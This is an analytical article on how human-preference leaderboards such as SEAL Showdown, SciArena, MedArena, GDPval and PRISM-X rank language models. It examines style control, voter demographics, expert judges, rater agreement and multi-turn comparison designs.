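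If 500 extra tokens add 0.15 to the log-odds of winning, a model that writes 500 tokens more than an equally strong rival will win about 54% of decided votes. Style control attributes this advantage to length and gives the two models the same score.

In the raw votes, answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties. Better models may also write more, which could explain the gap, but Scale AI found that length and formatting still helped after it accounted for the models' strengths.

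Prolific found no such advantage for longer answers on HUMAINE. A long answer may impress people more in a single comparison than over a six-turn conversation, though that is only a guess.

The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of six of the 13 models at launch.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
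| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth mainly because of its long answers. OpenAI's o3 gained from the formatting adjustment because it often returned plain text, which Scale displayed unchanged. With all three adjustments, GPT-5 Chat led with 1,113 points and Claude Opus 4.1 followed with 1,094. On the usual Elo scale, a 19-point gap means GPT-5 Chat would win about 53% of votes between the two, excluding ties.

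The adjustment for loading time is harder to justify. Users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. A reasoning model is slow because it works through a problem before it answers. If this work improves the answer, the adjustment will attribute part of the improvement to the delay and remove it from the model's score.

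### A representative ranking?

Gu (2025) promised "representative rankings from a global user base" in the launch announcement, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*. She contrasted Showdown with public leaderboards that rely on hobbyists, and said its users came from more than 100 countries and 200 professional domains and spoke 70 languages.

Scale's technical report from the same month describes a young and highly educated group of users. Of these users, 88.6% had a college degree and only 5.1% had a high school education or less. The median age was 31, and 58.2% were under 35. People 55 or over made up 7.4% of users, compared with more than a third of US adults.

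The figure for degrees is too high because it includes current students. Scale classified people by their résumés and defines its "college" category, 32% of users, as people currently enrolled in a college or university programme. Without them, the share with degrees falls to about 57%. Scale describes this remaining group as holders of advanced or professional degrees, but it includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. The users are still unusually educated, since most of those without a degree are students.

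The pool also doesn't match the world's population. Asia accounted for 32.3% of users but has nearly three-fifths of the world's people, while Africa accounted for 8.6% of users but has nearly a fifth of the world's people. North America accounted for 25.0% of users and Europe for 20.4%. English accounted for 64.8% of prompts.

Scale AI argues that its voters are casual users because about 60% of them had taken part in three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of all comparisons. But the application offers comparisons only occasionally, so even someone who talks to chatbots all day may vote rarely. Arena's early voters also cast few votes each, yet its founders expected most of them to be enthusiasts. People who are paid to help train AI models and use several of them in their free time are probably more familiar with chatbots than most of the public.

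The demographic information lets Scale publish separate rankings by age and continent. Gu reported that ChatGPT led in Europe and among users aged 30 to 50. Claude and ChatGPT tied for first among younger users and on the other continents. Gemini tied with them in Africa, in Oceania and among people over 50.

Small samples may explain those last results. Africa and Oceania supplied the fewest users of any continent, and people over 50 were the smallest of the three age groups. Fewer votes make the uncertainty ranges wider, so more models share a place. Gemini could therefore have tied for first in these groups even if their members liked it no more than other users did. Win rates with margins of error would settle the question, but Gu gave only the rankings.

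Scale therefore knows who Showdown's voters are, and they are varied, but they are not a sample of any defined public. They signed up to work for Scale, chose to use its chat application and agreed to vote in it. Scale could reweight their votes by age or country, but its ranking formula does not, so the overall leaderboard shows the preferences of this group.

### GPT-5 near the bottom

In November 2025, Scale AI added the reasoning version of GPT-5 to its leaderboard. The leader at launch had been GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT for replies without reasoning. According to Scale's blog post *SEAL Showdown*, GPT-5 Chat still shared first place, but the reasoning version at its default setting ranked 19th of 22 models. Scale called this surprising, because GPT-5 did well on other benchmarks, and looked for an explanation in three places.

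It first examined the amount of reasoning, which developers can set to low, medium or high. It also compared programming prompts with other prompts, since OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for programming and for *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

| Model and setting | Rank with style control | Rank without style control | Programming prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
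| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5, low | 14 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5, medium | 19 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-5, high | 21 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

The programming comparison covers 18 models, and the other columns cover 22. More reasoning led to a worse rank. Scale says this holds with and without style control, although the low and medium reasoning settings tie without it. Reasoning is of little use for most of what Showdown's users ask. Only 12.4% of prompts in the technical report concerned programming, and 4.0% were reasoning tasks. Claude's thinking versions beat its ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the ranking much.

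GPT-5 also gained little on programming prompts. It ranked two places higher there at the low setting and slightly lower at the other two. Even the gain at the low setting may not be real, because the smaller number of such prompts should have made ties more common and improved many models' ranks. But Scale AI acknowledges that programming questions in a chat window are unlike the agentic work for which OpenAI designed the model.

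To test whether the setting mattered, Scale then asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models. GPT-5 won only 25% of decided votes against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26% against Claude Opus 4.1. It won more than half only against o4-mini, with 53%. Scale gives the total as 846 comparisons, but the numbers for the 12 opponents add up to 918. Each opponent had between 55 and 84 comparisons, enough to show that GPT-5 lost to nine of them but too few to show whether it did better or worse than o3, Llama 4 Maverick or o4-mini.

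This experiment makes it less likely that GPT-5 ranked low because voters were in the middle of their own conversations. It doesn't show that a different group of people would agree, because Scale doesn't say that the annotators came from outside its usual workforce. HUMAINE is better evidence of that, because its raters also preferred an older OpenAI chat model to the GPT-5.6 models. The same preference has appeared in two groups that were recruited differently, though both mostly discuss everyday subjects.

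### Voice Showdown

In March 2026 Scale extended the method to speech. *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026) reported that Showdown had by then collected over 29 million prompts from more than 300,000 users. Scale also opened a waiting list for ChatLab to the general public, so later voters may include people who have never worked for Scale.

*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. There are two leaderboards. In Dictate, people speak and compare two written answers. In Speech-to-Speech, they compare two spoken answers and must hear at least three seconds of each before they vote. They can then give a reason for their choice: the losing model misheard them, gave an inadequate answer or sounded worse. Comparisons appear on fewer than 5% of voice prompts, and never after an utterance shorter than five seconds.

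Speech makes it harder to keep the models anonymous, because users know the voice they have been talking to. The application therefore gives their current model a new voice for the comparison and matches the apparent gender of the two voices. This seems to work, since Gosai and colleagues estimated almost no advantage for the current model on either leaderboard. They also delay the faster answer so that both start together, which removes the need to adjust for loading time later.

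Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash tied for first among eight models in Dictate. In Speech-to-Speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio and GPT-4o Audio tied for first among six. After style control, GPT-4o Audio led with 1,102 points, followed by Grok Voice with 1,093 and Gemini with 1,075.

The composition of the pool matters a great deal because the best model depends on the language. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o Audio led in Arabic and Turkish, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio was strongest in French and Grok Voice was competitive in Japanese and Portuguese. English accounted for 65% of the comparisons. GPT-4o Audio would probably have scored higher with more Turkish speakers and fewer French speakers, even if nobody had changed their mind.

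GPT Realtime 1.5 came last. It replied in English to about 20% of prompts in other languages, compared with about 10% for its predecessor, GPT Realtime. Voters blamed poor understanding of speech for 51% of its losses. When one user mentioned an interview with a company called Quest Management, it responded with information about risk management.

These two models also show a limit of the Bradley-Terry method. The newer model scored 920 and the older one 962, so the newer model should win about 44% of decided votes between them. Gosai and colleagues report that it won only about a quarter. They do not give the number of direct comparisons, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a single strength score per model evidently does not fully describe how these two compare.

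### Showdown in 2026

In early March 2026, Scale AI's main text leaderboard had 26 models, with GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash tied for first. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was 11th, and GPT-5 was 24th. By late May, Scale Labs, the company's research division, listed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Chat and two versions of Claude Opus 4.7 as tied for first. GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, was third, so extra reasoning no longer kept a model far from the top.

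Gu wrote at launch that Showdown was based on millions of real conversations. The vote counts for the 26 models in the March ranking add up to about 334,000. Each comparison between two of these models is counted twice, so the ranking used between 167,000 and 334,000 comparisons involving them. Most of the conversations therefore contributed no vote.

Scale may since have closed the leaderboard. By late October 2026, Scale Labs no longer listed it among its leaderboards, and in early November the Scale Labs menu had no link to Showdown. Scale does not appear to have announced a closure.

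### Rules for models, and closed votes

Scale wrote Showdown's rules with *The Leaderboard Illusion* in mind and cites the paper in its technical report. Scale promised to remove a model only if the public could no longer use it or if the same company had replaced it with a newer model of the same type. Every model would stay on the leaderboard for at least 30 days, with 30 days' notice and a visible countdown before removal. Scale would also keep a public list of retired models. These rules address the silent removals that Singh and colleagues found on Arena.

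The rules are weaker on private testing. The public leaderboard shows only publicly available models, but Arena had the same rule while companies tested unreleased variants there. Scale can also collect votes on models it doesn't list, as it did for the low and high settings of GPT-5. Its published policies do not cover whether a developer may test several private variants and release the most popular one.

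Scale admits only verified users and allows each person one account, to prevent people from voting under several names. This should make organised manipulation harder than on a site that anyone can visit.

Scale AI also promised not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings. It will share data from a substantially similar source only after 60 days. The delay stops developers from training on the newest prompts, but they could still learn what Showdown's voters like from the older data, because people's tastes in length, tone and formatting are unlikely to change much in two months.

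Because the votes aren't public, outsiders can't refit the ranking with population weights or check whether Gemini's ties among older users reflect preference or small samples. They also can't test whether people who choose Claude judge differently from people who choose Gemini. HUMAINE's published votes make this kind of check possible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* also provides 128,287 individual arena-style comparisons under an open licence.

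Scale has good reasons to protect its users' messages, and says its researchers never read them in raw form. But most of these checks need only the two models, the verdict, the lengths of the answers and a few broad facts about the voter, such as age band and continent. Scale already treats similar data as safe to share with outside parties after 60 days, and it could publish these records on the same schedule.

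## What changes when the judges are domain experts?

Several projects choose raters for their expertise, because a rater's age, country or politics does not show whether that person can spot a wrong drug dose or an invented citation. In some projects, experts ask questions from their own work and vote on the answers, while in others they compare answers to tasks set in advance. Arena still lets anyone vote, but it publishes a separate ranking based only on prompts it classes as expert-level.

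Who asks the question matters as well as who judges the answer. A doctor who asks her own question knows what she needs, but if she doesn't already know the answer, she can't easily tell which model got it right. A professional who grades a preset task should know what good work looks like, though the task may not resemble what people ask chatbots. A difficult prompt is weak evidence that the person who wrote it is an expert.

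### Researchers and clinicians with their own questions

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on questions about the scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to study for use in drugs. The site searches a database of papers and gives the 30 most relevant results to two models, which each write a long answer with citations. Another model then removes bold text, lists and other formatting so the answers look alike. The user votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

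The first voters were 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. The site is now open to the public, and a public vote counts if the voter accepts the terms of use and passes the test for suspicious voting that Arena's founders proposed. Zhao and colleagues describe no check on these voters' qualifications.

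It is unclear how many of the votes came from experts. Zhao and colleagues report 20,832 votes from the initial phase, or about 204 per researcher. But the comparisons in their January 2026 leaderboard add up to almost the same number, even though they should include public votes too.

OpenAI's o3 led that leaderboard with 1,151 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,126 and GPT-5 with 1,123. Zhao and colleagues write that GPT-5 leads in natural science and in the humanities and social sciences, but in their results o3 scores highest in natural science and Claude Opus 4.1 scores highest in the humanities, 55 points ahead of o3. Claude had only 341 comparisons across all four fields, and a score based on a quarter of them would have a margin of error of about 75 points either way.

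*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) applies the same idea to medicine and checks its voters more strictly. American clinicians log in through Doximity, a professional network that verifies their licences, or enter their national provider number. Clinicians elsewhere must give their credentials, which nobody verifies. Between March and November 2025, 357 people cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. More than 84% of those who stated their credentials were physicians, and 62% of the voters had at least five years of licensed experience.

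The clinicians asked for help choosing treatments, explaining migraines to patients and appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug. Only about a third of their questions resembled the factual ones in standard medical benchmarks.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, but Wu and colleagues contradict themselves about second place, which they give to Gemini 2.5 Pro in their text and GPT-4o in their main table. The table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because it had too few votes. GPT-4o scored 1,103 points to the leader's 1,128, and the uncertainty ranges of these two models overlap heavily. After controlling for style, Wu and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first in the text and GPT-4o first in the table.

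The clinicians also ranked GPT-4o above o1 and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Experts therefore don't always favour reasoning models, even though o3 and GPT-5 did well among SciArena's voters.

### Professionals who grade finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses set tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on real pieces of their work. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and each had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. A typical task takes a professional almost seven hours and produces a document such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

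Most arenas compare two models, but GDPval compares a model's work with a person's. Other professionals from the same occupation read the assignment and its reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 results. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Commercial bias is less of a worry here because OpenAI reported that a competitor's model had beaten its own. Claude stood out for layout and appearance, and GPT-5 for accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions.

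The grading was not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who knew these habits could have guessed which model had produced a file.

A Bradley-Terry score or a win rate also counts every loss the same, however good or bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's. In nearly half, the work was usable but weaker.

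GDPval's assignments also contain all the context a model needs, which everyday requests rarely do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. MedArena's hurried questions, one of which was just "bipolar 8", more directly test a model's ability to fill in such gaps.

Writing often has no correct answer for an expert to check, but Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* uses professional writers to judge creative, business and everyday writing. The judges come from Surge's own workforce and include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,118 points (uncertainty range 1,097 to 1,139), followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075.

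Surge AI also says that casual voters miss holes in the story when they judge fiction, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Any attentive reader could notice this, so the example is a better argument for careful reading than for professional judges.

### Arena Expert and its unverified experts

Arena launched its expert ranking in November 2025. LMArena's launch announcement, *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, also sorted prompts into 23 occupational fields and came with a public dataset of 5,000 expert conversations. Arena describes the people who wrote these prompts as expert users, but the site does not require visitors to prove who they are, so the label is based on what they typed.

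Filtering for expert prompts changes the ranking a great deal. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the style-controlled general and expert scores of 139 models, using votes up to December 1, 2025. On the general leaderboard, Grok 4.1 had 1,465 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460. On expert prompts, Grok fell to 1,440 and Claude rose to 1,545. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that Claude would win 49% of decided votes against Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

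The median reasoning model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median model without reasoning scored 9 points lower. There were many exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without reasoning but only about 52 with it, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 11.

Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. But the prompts alone could widen the gaps if leading models differ more on difficult proofs than on everyday requests.

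An experiment in the founders' paper shows how large this effect can be. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on several topics, using 30 prompts for each. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. The same AI judge scored every comparison, so its standards can't explain the difference. These models were older and much further apart in ability than Claude and Grok, so the percentages don't apply to those two, but harder prompts can clearly separate two models without expert voters.

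### Do engineers judge code differently, or ask for different code?

Scale can go further than Arena because it knows its voters' jobs. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 583,043 opening prompts and 108,176 comparisons from Showdown's users. They used a language model to assign the latest job title on each person's résumé to one of 12 professions.

The professions use chatbots differently. Requests to solve a problem made up 71% of software engineers' prompts, while legal professionals were unusually likely to ask for help with writing. Professionals also ask harder questions in their own fields. Gu and colleagues classed 51% of legal professionals' legal prompts and 61% of medical professionals' medical prompts as highly difficult.

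Even within one subject, experts and other people ask about different things. Health professionals sent 11% of all health prompts, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and less than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue.

To see whether profession also affects votes, Gu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the comparisons with and without adjustments for profession. They measured the improvement in fit with a likelihood-ratio statistic. If profession made no difference, the statistic would average 209, the number of parameters added, and would rarely exceed 260. It was 393, or 305 when they also accounted for the topic of the prompt, both far more than chance would produce.

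They conclude that profession affects preferences beyond broad topic. The excess over 209 falls from 184 to 96 once the statistical model includes topic, so topic explains about half of the apparent effect of profession. Both effects are small. If most contests were close to even, an excess of 184 across 108,176 votes would correspond to a typical shift of about two percentage points in a chatbot's chance of winning, and an excess of 96 to about one and a half points.

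A few individuals may account for part of the remaining effect, because a standard test of this kind, like HUMAINE's model, treats repeat votes by the same person as independent. One lawyer who votes hundreds of times for Claude could make lawyers as a group seem to prefer it. Clustering votes by person would correct for this.

The most specific finding comes from 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, in which software engineers and other users preferred different model families. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both with and without extended reasoning, scored higher among engineers than among everyone else.

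The group Gu and colleagues call "non-experts" includes all other professions. Scale puts data, IT and cybersecurity workers in a separate category from software engineers, so some of the non-experts probably write code for a living. If so, the true difference between people who can program and people who can't may be larger than the one Scale found.

It is also uncertain whether engineers have different standards, because Claude's models may just be better at the kind of code that engineers request. Technology professionals wrote half of the prompts about running large server systems but only 19% of those about building and training AI models. Controlling for broad topic can't rule that explanation out, because both kinds of request fall under technology, and Gu and colleagues did not control for difficulty.

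A crossed experiment, in which engineers and non-engineers judge answers to each other's prompts, would show whether the prompts or the judges explain a difference in their votes. Suppose a Claude model wins 50% of votes from non-engineers on their own prompts and 58% from engineers on theirs. The prompts would explain the difference if non-engineers also gave Claude 58% on the engineers' prompts, and the judges would explain it if non-engineers still gave Claude 50%. Scale has both groups and their prompts, so it could run this test.

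The same uncertainty affects comparisons between leaderboards. GPT-5 ranked third of 38 models on SciArena, while its reasoning version ranked 19th of 22 on Showdown. Researchers may value thorough answers more than Showdown's users do. But models on SciArena also have to combine 30 extracts from the literature into a cited summary, and reasoning is more likely to help with that than with everyday questions.

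### What experts notice

The main argument for expert judges is that they can recognise errors that look convincing to other people. In MedArena's comments, for example, one clinician rejected both answers about a microscope image and pointed out that one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver. Another noticed that a model had cited a nonexistent reference. A lay rater could have caught the false reference by searching for it, but probably couldn't have caught the misidentified tissue.

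SciArena offers more systematic evidence. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model, o4-mini, to check whether each citation supported the claim next to it, and then estimated how citations affected votes. They compared the results with those from Search Arena, where visitors judge models that search the web. In the table, a positive number means the feature made an answer more likely to win.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
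|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as useful ones. SciArena's voters penalised them, which suggests that they read the citations or knew the papers. But the two sites again differ in their questions as well as their voters, and someone asking for a literature review has more reason to check the sources than someone asking for a museum's opening hours. SciArena's figure for irrelevant citations also includes those that contradict the claim. The two sites' estimates come from separate statistical models, so their signs are more informative than their exact sizes.

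Experts respond to presentation. On MedArena, answers were more likely to win if they had more bold text and less likely if they had more lists. Winning answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for losing answers, but length had no clear effect once Wu and colleagues accounted for formatting and the models' strengths.

About one vote in ten came with a written reason. Roughly a third of these reasons were about depth and detail, and a fifth were about accuracy. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that clinicians also mentioned clarity more often than accuracy, but in their results accuracy was the more common reason. Clinicians may still care about accuracy despite its low share, because it gives no reason to prefer either answer when both are correct.

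In the founders' check of Arena's votes, the two graduate students judged the same answers as the voters, so differences between prompts can't explain the result. The agreement rates depended on which models were paired:

| Who agreed with whom | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 90% | 79% |
| Voters and student 1 | 73% | 74% |
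| Voters and student 2 | 78% | 83% |

With Llama as the opponent, the students agreed with each other much more often than with anonymous voters. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, student 2 agreed with anonymous voters slightly more often than with student 1. The sample is too small to make much of that reversal, but the students clearly agreed more with each other than with the voters in only one of the two pairings.

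Even that advantage may have come from looking up facts rather than from expertise. An ordinary voter with a search engine and as much time might have caught the same errors.

It is also unclear how much MedArena's results reflect effort rather than medical knowledge. Its clinicians spent an average of two and a half minutes on each comparison, though the median was only 55 seconds. Wu and colleagues say most Arena users take a few seconds, but they cite no measurement. To show the value of medical knowledge itself, a study would have to give lay raters the same answers, time and tools as the clinicians.

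### How often do experts agree?

Zhao and colleagues tested agreement on 400 comparisons, 100 from each of SciArena's four fields. A second researcher with a similar background agreed with the first in 82% of cases. When the original researchers rejudged comparisons at least two weeks later, they repeated their earlier verdict 94% of the time.

If two experts had the same standards and differed only through occasional carelessness, they would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdict. The 12-percentage-point gap between the two rates therefore suggests lasting differences in what researchers want from an answer, although some may have remembered their earlier votes. The gap was widest in the humanities and social sciences, where researchers repeated their own verdicts 96% of the time but agreed with a colleague only 78% of the time.

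Some of this disagreement may arise because a second researcher can't know exactly why the first one asked. GDPval's assignments avoid that problem by stating what the client needs, yet its graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GDPval's graders judged large pieces of work in many formats and the studies may have treated ties differently.

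A simple calculation shows what 71% could mean. Suppose that one piece of work is always truly better, that there are no ties and that graders make independent errors. If each grader is right with probability *p*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a *p* of about 82%. A majority of three such graders would be right 92% of the time, which is a good reason to use several graders per comparison. But the calculation assumes there is a right answer. Where experts differ in taste, adding graders only gives a more precise estimate of how they are divided.

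The same calculation makes AI graders look less impressive. OpenAI trained one that agreed with GDPval's professionals 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues note is only five points below the rate at which the professionals agreed with each other. But under the assumptions above, the AI grader would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a professional. On SciArena's votes, the best AI judge, o3, matched the human choice in 65% of comparisons that had a winner, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

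Zhao and colleagues also checked votes from SciArena's public phase. Three of them reviewed 50 votes each. Of the 133 votes they could assess, they judged 12 (9%) wrong and another 17% debatable. This is a weaker test than asking reviewers to vote independently, because a reviewer who knows how someone voted may find reasons to accept it.

Although all three reviewers were researchers working on this platform, they didn't know the subject well enough to assess the other 17 votes (one vote in nine). A doctorate or a medical licence qualifies someone to judge a fairly narrow range of answers.

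### Small panels and matters of taste

Dividing experts by specialty makes the rankings more relevant but leaves few votes for each. MedArena names Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model for neurology and psychiatry because it won 8 of its 13 comparisons there, but its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%. GPT-4o leads in radiology and pathology with 16 wins out of 24. These results can help researchers decide what to test next, but a hospital should not choose a model based on them.

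Small panels also struggle to keep up with new releases. When Wu and colleagues published their ranking in March 2026, they had too few votes to report on some of the most recent models. In SciArena's January 2026 ranking, GPT-5.1 had 200 comparisons, while o3, several months older, had more than 1,000. A new model can therefore seem to trail an older one because few experts have compared them yet.

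More expert votes would not settle questions on which experts have no special authority. On MedArena, presentation and clarity accounted for 60% of the reasons clinicians gave when the task was to communicate with patients. A neurologist can tell whether an explanation of migraine is correct, but patients, who did not vote on MedArena, can better judge whether it is clear and reassuring.

Domain experts' training does not settle questions of value. An oncologist can check a model's claim that a treatment adds two months of life on average and causes severe nausea, but that knowledge does not determine whether the two months are worth the nausea, or how firmly a chatbot should recommend the treatment. An overall vote combines the oncologist's medical judgment with personal views on these questions, and a leaderboard of expert votes will count both as expertise.

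## Do longer conversations and discussion among raters change the verdict?

Leaderboard organizers can ask the same raters to talk to the models for longer before voting, to give a more detailed verdict than "A is better", or to discuss the answers with one another. A longer conversation gives a rater more evidence about the models. A detailed verdict, such as a score out of 100 or a written reason, records more of the rater's opinion, and giving it may make the rater think harder. Discussion can change the opinion itself, because a rater may hear a good argument or feel pressure to agree.

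### Four ways to compare models over several turns

Comparing chatbots fairly is harder after the opening message, because what people write next depends on the answer they have just read. Suppose someone asks two chatbots for help with a neighbour who plays loud music at night. Model A asks whether the user has spoken to the neighbour yet, and Model B writes a polite letter to the neighbour. If the user replies "Yes, twice" to both, A can go on to suggest a complaint to the landlord, but the reply doesn't fit B's letter, which asked the user nothing. "Make it firmer" would favour B instead, because A has no letter to revise.

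HUMAINE sends every message to both models, so this can happen at any turn after the first. Users can avoid the problem by writing follow-ups general enough for both, but this makes the conversation less natural.

The researchers behind PRISM, the 2024 dataset that links ratings of chatbots to a survey of the raters, avoided mismatched follow-ups by having participants rate up to four models' answers to an opening message, then continue only with the model they had rated highest. At each later turn, they rated two answers from that model. A user who liked B's letter could ask for a firmer version, but couldn't find out whether A's question would have led to better advice. The later ratings compare only B's answers with each other, so they can't show whether B is better than A over a whole conversation.

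SEAL Showdown inserts a comparison into a chat that is already under way. If a user asks model A for a letter and A replies with a question, both models can respond to the user's answer, but B has to continue a conversation that A shaped. B might have written a good letter at the start without needing to ask, and it gets no credit for that. The vote also covers only one answer from each model.

In *PRISM-X*, a later study with some of PRISM's participants, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) gave each person a separate chat with each model, so that every follow-up fits the reply before it. For example, the user can answer "Yes, twice" to a question from model A and ask model B for a firmer letter. But the conversations soon differ in content and length, and the user may put more effort into one than another. Something the user learns from A may also improve their next message to B.

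| Design | Example | What it holds constant | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message to both models | HUMAINE | The user's words at every turn | A follow-up may suit only one model |
| Winner carried forward | PRISM | The opening message | Losing models get no second turn |
| Comparison within an ongoing chat | SEAL Showdown | The conversation before the vote | One model has shaped the conversation, and the vote covers a single answer |
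| Separate parallel chats | PRISM-X | The user and the opening message | The conversations diverge, and the user may favour one with more effort |

### PRISM's participants return

PRISM-X also tested whether people change their minds between the first answer and the end of a conversation. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants, living in 52 countries, came back. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of the researchers worked, paid for the human study.

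The participants had become much more experienced with chatbots. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used one daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their preferences had changed far less. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted.

Each participant judged four models without knowing which was which. All were versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta:

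- The *standard* model was the one Meta had released.
- The *pooled* model had further training on the PRISM ratings of all participants together.
- The *personal* model had similar training, plus a small component fitted to each participant's own ratings.
- The *prompted* model received a written description of the participant with its instructions.

The session had four rounds, each on a different topic: anything the participant liked, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants typed one opening message, read an answer from each of four models and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four in separate panels for at least two minutes, dividing their messages as they wished. At the end they ranked the models, scored each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.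 Sessions took 52 minutes on average, and the study produced 8,473 conversations.

### First choices and final rankings

The models ranked in the same order after the whole conversation as after one answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the odds ratios that Kirk and colleagues estimated for rounds without technical errors.

| Model | Favourite after one answer | Ranked first after the conversation |
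|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | about 33% |
| Pooled | 28.5% | about 31% |
| Standard | 22.0% | about 20% |
| Prompted | 17.7% | about 16% |

The longer conversation raised the combined share of the two models with extra training from 60% to about 65%, but a leaderboard based only on the first answer would have ranked the four models in the same order.

These totals don't show how many people changed their minds. If 50 participants switch from the personal model to the pooled one and 50 others switch the opposite way, the shares stay the same. The design may also have discouraged switching, because everyone had to name a favourite before the conversation continued, and some may have stuck with that choice. A second group that gave only a final ranking would show whether this mattered.

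The four models were also closely related, most with the same 8 billion parameters, so there was little reason to expect one to handle long conversations much better than another. The conversations were not very long either, with participants writing at least three messages in 59% of them. PRISM-X is therefore good evidence that a few extra turns don't overturn a ranking of similar models, but it provides little evidence about models that differ in how well they remember an instruction from ten messages earlier.

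Unplanned errors in the experiment suggest that late turns may have little effect on scores, even when people judge the whole conversation. In about 7% of conversations, the site displayed an error message instead of an answer. An error in the first turn lowered the conversation's score by 56 points out of 100. Later errors lowered it by about 9 points on average, and those from the third turn onwards made almost no difference.

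Participants may have forgiven late errors because the errors were obviously technical, or because the model had already been useful. A wrong answer at the fifth turn might bother them more than a message about missing hardware. Still, when raters judge a whole conversation, some parts of it may not affect their verdict. Leaderboard operators could test this by showing some raters a conversation and others the same conversation with a factual mistake near the end.

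### Do people agree with themselves?

PRISM-X collected several kinds of verdict on the same conversations, so it can also show what a more detailed rating adds. Within a round, 65% of the methods agreed on the top model on average. Scores and willingness to pay matched most often, in 72% of cases.

Kirk and colleagues also turned each participant's scores into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that the person had given directly. They used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings. Four models make six pairs, so

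tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for random ones. The participants' average tau was 0.57, so roughly 79% of pairs of models were in the same order, ignoring ties. The top model was the same in 68.8% of rounds.

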